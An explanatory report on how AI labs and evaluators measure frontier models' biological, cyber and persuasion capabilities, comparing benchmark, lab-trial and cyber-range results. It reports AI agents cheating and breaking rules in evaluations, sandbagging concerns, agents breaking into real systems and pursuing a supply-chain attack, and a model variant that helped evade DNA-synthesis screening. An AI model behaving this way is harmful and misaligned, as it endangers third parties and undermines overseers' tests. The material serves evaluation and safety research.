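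VCT scores from different reports may not be comparable. The full test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the remaining text-only questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's report on o3 used an early variant with a slightly different set of questions. The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

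A model's own score doesn't show how much of its knowledge a novice could use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also consult several models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

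Access to the models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts without AI. Novices with models beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one.

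These effects are large, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 57 participants suggests. Ten people without a science background took the multiple-choice and short-answer tests, including the VCT, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but ten people may not represent novices in general, and some of the 57 had experience evaluating or prompting language models. Participants also knew when they had a model. Most of those taking the written tests were staff paid by the hour with no reward for good answers, so they may have tried less hard without a model.

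Models gave no measurable help on one benchmark, Long-Form Virology, an expert-level design exercise. Novices with models averaged 53.4%, and those without averaged 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the published paper behind the exercise, so participants had to interpret it but didn't have to find it. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, though, much of the benefit on the other tests may have come from finding information faster.

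### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally block hazardous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and those assessing their samples did not know who had used a model.

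The trial's five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people who could use models, 4 did this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

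Other measures seemed to favor the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, that group was ahead on 21.

Because so few people had completed the main sequence, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that someone with an AI model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the AI models helped at all at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other versions of the Bayesian model did give broadly similar pooled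 estimates.

The table compares the main results of the two studies.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 58.2% | No baseline |
| Cell culture in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% | No baseline |
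| Three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | No baseline |

The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, a possible source of bias because a weak result suits the industry. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main endpoint in advance and wrote the analysis code before they learned who was in which group.

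### Why the computer and the laboratory disagree

The two studies used nearly the same models, so the common objection that the trial's models are out of date can't explain why the studies disagree. The objection does matter when applying the trial's results to a model released in late 2026, because participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and VCT scores have kept rising since. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

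The trial's small size is a better explanation. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and this one had less than a third of that. The main endpoint is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

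Sample size probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The upper end of the combined estimate is 2.62, while accuracy in the computer-based study rose by a factor of about 3.5. This comparison is rough, because the computer-based estimate is also uncertain and a success rate that starts high has little room to grow. Over half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, so help from a model could not have doubled that rate. Still, the laboratory results showed no effect as large as the one on the VCT, and an effect of that size would probably have appeared somewhere in them.

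Another explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to recognise healthy samples, which people learn by watching and practising. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. It also fits with how opinions changed during the trial, as people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models increasingly believed they were missing out.

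But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet far more people succeeded than they expected, even without a model. In molecular cloning, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the right ones about as often. They struggled partly because the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A better model could fix these errors in written advice without improving anyone's manual skill.

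Written tests may also overstate how much a model helps in practice, even before anyone enters a laboratory, because a novice's questions may draw less out of a model than the expert-written ones on a test. The computer-based study measured part of this loss. On its molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3%, about half as much.

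The trial showed signs of the same problem. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Existing benchmarks may also miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because they use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. OpenAI gave this warning in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks.

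The gap between what a model can do and what users achieve with it could shrink, however. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in using language models, and Hong and colleagues say the results may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. They advise against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Those stages involve a lot of reading and planning, and a model might help more with them than with work at the bench.

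Most plausibly, mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit in the laboratory that the trial was too small to measure well, and written tests made that benefit look much larger. There is less evidence that manual skill is a fixed barrier. Testing that properly would require a trial in which the models' written advice was reliably correct, so that any remaining failures came from carrying it out.

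### SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model scored roughly three percentage points higher on the VCT and somewhat higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but lower on a molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. All of its scores were far above the median expert's. SecureBio concluded that there were "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

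That seems a fair summary, and the changes may be even less meaningful than they look. With 279 questions, the standard error of a 61% score can be as high as three points, so the VCT gain could easily come from the choice of questions. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, which reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs but not from the choice of questions. The gain was about the same on an updated VCT with fewer shortcuts, which makes it less likely that the model was exploiting flaws in the original.

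The scores also leave out refused questions. In extreme cases from an earlier SecureBio assessment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests, yet had the highest scores on the ones they answered. Reports should therefore give the refusal rate alongside any refusal-adjusted score.

SecureBio's biggest concern came from its test of whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, rather than from its knowledge tests. With both models' safety restrictions removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. But an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with only the outer safety filters switched off refused just 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The most practical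 result of the assessment therefore concerned a safeguard rather than the model's measured ability, which had barely changed.

### OpenAI on GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, shows how much refusals can affect a score. OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights (learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who can use it.

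On a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. The two models have identical weights, so the 15-point gap isn't evidence of a difference in underlying knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, a difference more than large enough to explain the gap in scores.

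OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%, so GPT-Rosalind-6 falls just short on the unadjusted score. Counting refusals as right answers raises its score to 85.0%. That is probably too high as an estimate of its knowledge, but the model would need to get only about a quarter of the refused questions right to reach 80%, so the conclusion that it knows enough to pass is quite safe.

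The adjustment added 6.7 points, less than the 9.4% refusal rate, probably because OpenAI scored the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. If the model refused a question a few times but usually answered it, the question would count towards the refusal rate without needing a score adjustment.

After the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the High threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. The addendum lists eight biology tests, and the four with High thresholds seem to be the biological-risk test, two on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and one on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI cautions that its tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine whether a model could help cause biological harm.

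On the same day, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, Infobae reports. SecureBio, which ran the test, had let Astra, but not the comparison models, search the web. The correction is small, but about as large as the differences people cite as progress from one model to the next.

OpenAI separates tests that bear on the High threshold from tests that bear on Critical, and runs others only for information. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High, though it scored slightly lower than earlier models on the High-level tests and slightly higher on the Critical-level tests. The rise matters more because Critical is the threshold still in question, whereas a slight fall on High-level tests does little to show that a model has dropped below High, particularly if it already scores well above experts.

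thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in biology, but he is not confident, partly because he worries about sandbagging. OpenAI reports that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. That isn't evidence that it deliberately failed any of them, but it makes a low score on a Critical-level test less reassuring.

The exploratory tests come closer to measuring Critical capability than any question set does, but they have not settled whether the model has it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several of these tests. In one, the research group Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out without human direction, using harmless organisms and assuming an advanced facility. This is directly relevant to the part of Critical about completing the whole production cycle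 without human intervention. But OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold for the test yet, so no score could formally count as a warning.

In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get information about existing and new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. This supports keeping the model below Critical, but less strongly than it first appears, because OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, imitating someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. The Critical threshold depends on whether the model enables an expert to develop a new threat. An expert attacker would supply ideas, reject bad suggestions and keep going, so poor results from minimal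 prompts don't rule out that the model could help one.

The scores that support a High classification come from written tests, which probably overstate how much a model would help novices, the people the threshold is about. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but it applied the classification as a precaution.

### Anthropic on Mythos 5

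Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5 depends more on who the user is. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true because a model might speed up an expert team's work on a known weapon (CB-1) without helping it invent a new one. The model might also help with parts of a novel project, but not enough to meet the CB-2 wording.

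The laboratory trial has little bearing on either statement, because a well-resourced group already employs experts. For experts, a high score on a written test may be a reasonable guide to the model's usefulness, even if it is a poor guide for novices. In OpenAI's tests on legitimate work, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0% for its predecessor, which also suggests that experts would benefit. Those scores do not show by how much, because they measure the model's own answers rather than how much faster the scientists worked.

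Anthropic's and OpenAI's similar conclusions are not fully independent. An unofficial reference page, *SecureBio*, lists the VCT and a long-form virology test among the evaluations SecureBio helped develop for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview. SecureBio also ran the VCT on OpenAI's models. If the VCT overstates or understates what a model can do for an expert, both companies will have made the same mistake.

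## How do the cyber results conflict, and what was concluded from them?

Unlike a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, its hacking ability can be tested safely, by letting it attack an isolated copy of real software. The cyber results still conflict. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published scores of 100%, 42.4% and 39.0% on three tests of the same basic skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Two days earlier, it had classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity.

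### What each kind of test isolates

To attack an organisation, someone usually has to find a weakness, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the weakness), move from one machine to the next, and avoid detection until the attack is finished. Each kind of test covers only some of these tasks.

The "capture the flag" puzzles described earlier test single skills on small practice systems. On the hardest puzzles used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Every puzzle contains a planted flaw, so the model can assume that a solution exists, which a real attacker can't. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticises puzzles for their limited complexity and for rarely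 including defensive monitoring. The puzzles are also becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. OpenAI has retired its own set because of saturation.

Exploit benchmarks use real software. The evaluator gives the model a known flaw, and the model has to write an exploit for it. This tests exploit writing separately from finding flaws.

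In a search for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about, the evaluator gives the model current software and an objective without knowing whether there is a way in. Finding a zero-day is strong evidence of ability because the model can't have memorised the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, since there may have been nothing to find.

Simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps into a complete attack. A model can be good at each step and still lose track of a long operation or recover badly when something goes wrong.

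### Three scores for one model

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists all three exploit scores, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the scoring. All three tests involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 41 in V8 | 20 in V8, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | 869, of which 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel |
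| What earns credit | Each stage of progress, pooled over five attempts | Running code of the attacker's choice | Running code on the target by way of the intended flaw |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |

ExploitBench divides the work on each flaw into 16 stages, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts reaches that stage. Astra's perfect score therefore means it fully succeeded at least once on each of the 41 tasks, but doesn't show how reliably it can do so. A model that succeeded on 56% of independent attempts at every flaw would have about an even chance of scoring 100%. Astra's real rate is probably higher, since it got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

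OpenAI also thinks familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. ExploitBench counted this as a success, but ExploitGym would have counted it as a failure because it has a second AI model check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark to address the memory problem, but it changed more than the age of the flaws, so the drop from 100% to 39.0% does not measure how much Astra had memorised. The new version gives no credit for partial progress, and its targets include official Chrome releases as well as V8 itself. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full success, which would make 100% impossible. The new score also seems to be an average rather than a best result, because solving a whole number of the 20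 flaws would give a multiple of 5%. If OpenAI published the single-attempt success rate on the original 41 flaws, readers could see how much of the drop comes from scoring.

Sol's 5.5% on the rebuilt test is also misleading. OpenAI says the benchmark's 300-turn limit cut Sol off, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that figure, Astra's success rate is about three and a half times Sol's, rather than seven times.

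ExploitGym covers far more kinds of software than the other two, and it gives no partial credit, so a model that does nine tenths of the work on a challenge scores zero for it. Sampling error on Astra's 42.4% is only about three points either way across 869 challenges. OpenAI ran both models without the benchmark's usual six-hour limit.

All three scores can be right. They all show that Astra is clearly better than Sol, but they differ on how near it is to complete success because success is defined differently in each test. None of them could have settled whether Astra was Critical, because the model is given the flaw in each test, while the relevant part of the threshold requires it to find unknown ones. A score of 39.0% couldn't have ruled Critical out either, because an attacker doesn't need to exploit every flaw on a list.

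### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on expert assessments and preliminary internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing.

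On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, which requires either of two conditions. The first concerns exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems without human intervention, and the second concerns novel attacks planned from a high-level goal. OpenAI cited the ExploitBench score, the rebuilt benchmark (on which Astra had discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits), and tests led by its own security experts. It did not rank these, but the expert-led tests must have mattered most, because only they closely resemble the first condition.

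In those tests, according to the system card, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard research tools. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public release's security features, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

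This is strong rule-in evidence, but OpenAI showed slightly less than the wording of the threshold requires. Two targets may not count as "many". The experts' request to try the official browser release was a small human intervention, though it pointed out a problem with the target rather than suggesting a method. In its summary, OpenAI says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser standard than "without human intervention".

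Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, provides some evidence about breadth. Its 22 challenges are based on software of the kind OpenAI uses in its internal systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. However, OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components, so they are weaker examples of hardened critical systems than the browser or the operating system.

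The main contrary evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. The challenges in its FrontierCyber suite use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database system and a modern phone. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, called Elite. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although OpenAI's experts had apparently seen two such attacks.

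The results may differ because the test conditions did. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra the web and a large team of subagents. The two evaluators may also mean different things by "hardened". One of Irregular's browser tests had a major layer of protection switched off, so Astra's success there would not have been a complete attack on an ordinary browser. OpenAI says its own browser attack got through that layer.

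There are also reasons not to treat the Elite result as a ceiling. There were only seven Elite challenges, and failing all of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. Irregular's difficulty predictions were also not very accurate for Astra, which solved 63% of the Easy challenges but a larger share of the Hard ones (39%) than of the Medium ones (30%).

When one evaluator sees a success and another sees only failures, the success counts for more in judging whether the model can do something at all. The failures help show how often it can do it, which matters for the word "many" in the threshold. OpenAI's classification seems right to me as a judgement of what Astra could do with good support, but a strict reader of the threshold could have required a third or fourth target.

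### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's ranges are more relevant to the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. Its first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network with no defences, starting after the attacker has gained a foothold. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version did better the following month, but with only ten runs, the improvement could be due to chance. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, followed in December.

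| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The model was also still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so a higher limit might have changed the result.

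AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test simulates a research company with separate corporate, management and research networks, and the model has to obtain an administrator's credential from the research network. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that nobody planted a route to that goal. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 per solution, and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run does not count because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended it early.

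Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. In a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. The results are therefore good evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside such a network, but not of whether they could get in. The mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between models, since Sol presumably had the same head start and never finished. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

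Other features of the range made it easier than a well-run network. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. But the range was also tidier than most real networks, with no old, forgotten systems for an attacker to exploit. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human partner might have improved the models' results too.

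CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI thinks OpenAI's Critical rating is supported by how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. That is a fair judgment on the part of the second condition about novel strategies and a high-level goal. Whether the range counts as a hardened target is more debatable, because nobody was defending it.

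### What missing defenders change

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to detect and respond to intrusions. The earlier ranges had neither, and AISI notes that they also did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

This makes failure on a range more informative than success. A model that can't get through an undefended network will almost certainly do no better against a defended one, if the evaluator gave it enough time and the right tools. If the model succeeds, evaluators can no longer use that argument for its safety, but it may still be unable to beat a competent security team.

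Suppose, as a made-up example, that a security team has a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of 32 steps. A model that always succeeded against the undefended network would then succeed only 19% of the time, since 0.95³² is about 0.19. But an attacker who tried ten such networks would have an 88% chance of breaching at least one. Defenders can therefore greatly reduce the risk to one organisation, but they reduce the chance that at least one organisation is breached by much less. The example assumes that the chances are independent and that the model doesn't learn from being caught.

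There is little public evidence on the size of the effect. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company is promoting this kind of defence, so the figures need independent confirmation. Irregular's results are consistent with this finding. Astra improved on Sol in almost everything, but averaged only 52% to Sol's 51% on challenges about evading detection. If that small set of challenges is representative, Astra made the least progress on evading detection, which an undefended range doesn't test.

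Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction. According to Help Net Security, he called Zero Energy a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which makes sense because many lack such a team.

### Simulated targets and real ones

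Some people argue more generally that benchmark results overstate the danger of real attacks. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use, and that a model with a high score won't necessarily perform as well outside them. A real attacker would also have to get past a public model's safeguards, break into a network and act faster than the people monitoring it.

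Some benchmark successes may not show the intended skill. AISI checked five models for cheating in its cyber tests and found that all of them took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

The best reply is that models have found flaws in real systems, including the zero-days that OpenAI and Irregular reported. AISI also had several models examine a copy of its own research platform over two weeks, and they helped its engineers find a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The engineers worked alongside the models, however, so the exercise shows that models can help people find flaws, not that they can carry out an attack autonomously.

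The 2026 incidents are evidence about autonomous action. OpenAI says the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running ExploitGym at the time, and that Astra was not among them. The scoring rules in the Astra system card would give no credit for an answer obtained through such a break-in, because it did not come from the intended flaw. A model can therefore fail a benchmark task while breaking into a real company's defended systems.

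AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two cyber ranges in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. It later investigated an attack that Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued through the software supply chain, the outside code that other people's systems rely on.

These incidents show that models can cause harm outside a simulation, but they don't give a success rate. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed unnoticed, or how the same agents would fare against a typical bank or power company. Critics of benchmarks therefore have good reason to object to turning a range score into a probability of a successful attack. Their case against the Critical classification is weaker, because that classification depends on what a model can do, and OpenAI had tests of this on a real browser and a real operating system.

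## How do the persuasion results conflict, and what was concluded from them?

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. In September Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own safety framework. Both companies knew that models can change people's minds, but there is no agreement on what test result would show that this ability is dangerous.

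The thresholds for biology and cyber describe things few people can do, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a hardened system, but people persuade each other every day. A model that talks people into giving to charity uses much the same skill as one that talks them into a fraud. One possible threshold is beating human experts, but even the best human persuader can't do much damage one conversation at a time, while a mediocre persuader that could talk to a million people at once might.

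The definition of harm is also disputed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. It counts manipulation as harmful even when it fails. The researchers note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

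Researchers also measure different outcomes. They may ask people how convincing an argument was, compare people's opinions before and after a conversation, ask again months later, or see whether people act, for instance by giving money. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The preprint, from AISI and the University of Oxford, first appeared in June 2026.

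In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a model or a person. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

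| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, and no individual human had an estimated effect that large. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

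Limiting the models' message length and speed made much more difference. They normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to +1.6). With these limits, the models also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect.

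Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong, so asking people to rate a conversation is a poor way to find out whether a model misled them.

The models' lead matters even though it depends on speed, because nobody running an influence campaign would slow the model down. But the lead may not hold in speech, or in messaging apps where people expect short replies.

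The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The model was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain (11.3p to 18.1p).

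### Why other results look smaller

Most of the effect fades over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions five to ten months after the original conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

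An earlier study found more lasting change, but over a shorter period. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. After one month, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would have been left after five months. The 2026 follow-up found about 14% after five to ten months. This suggests the effect fades more slowly over time, though the two studies used different models and the follow-up estimate is uncertain.

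How much the fading matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants to change public opinion for years would have to keep persuading the same people, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the payment goes through.

The choice of control group can change the size of the reported effect even when the data stay the same. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. That implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A researcher would therefore report that the conversation had an effect of about 10 points if the control group received no persuasion, but about 3 if it read the message.

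Akbulut and colleagues made the second kind of comparison. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to argue for one side, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. The topics were public policy, a choice between two investments, and a choice between two health supplements.

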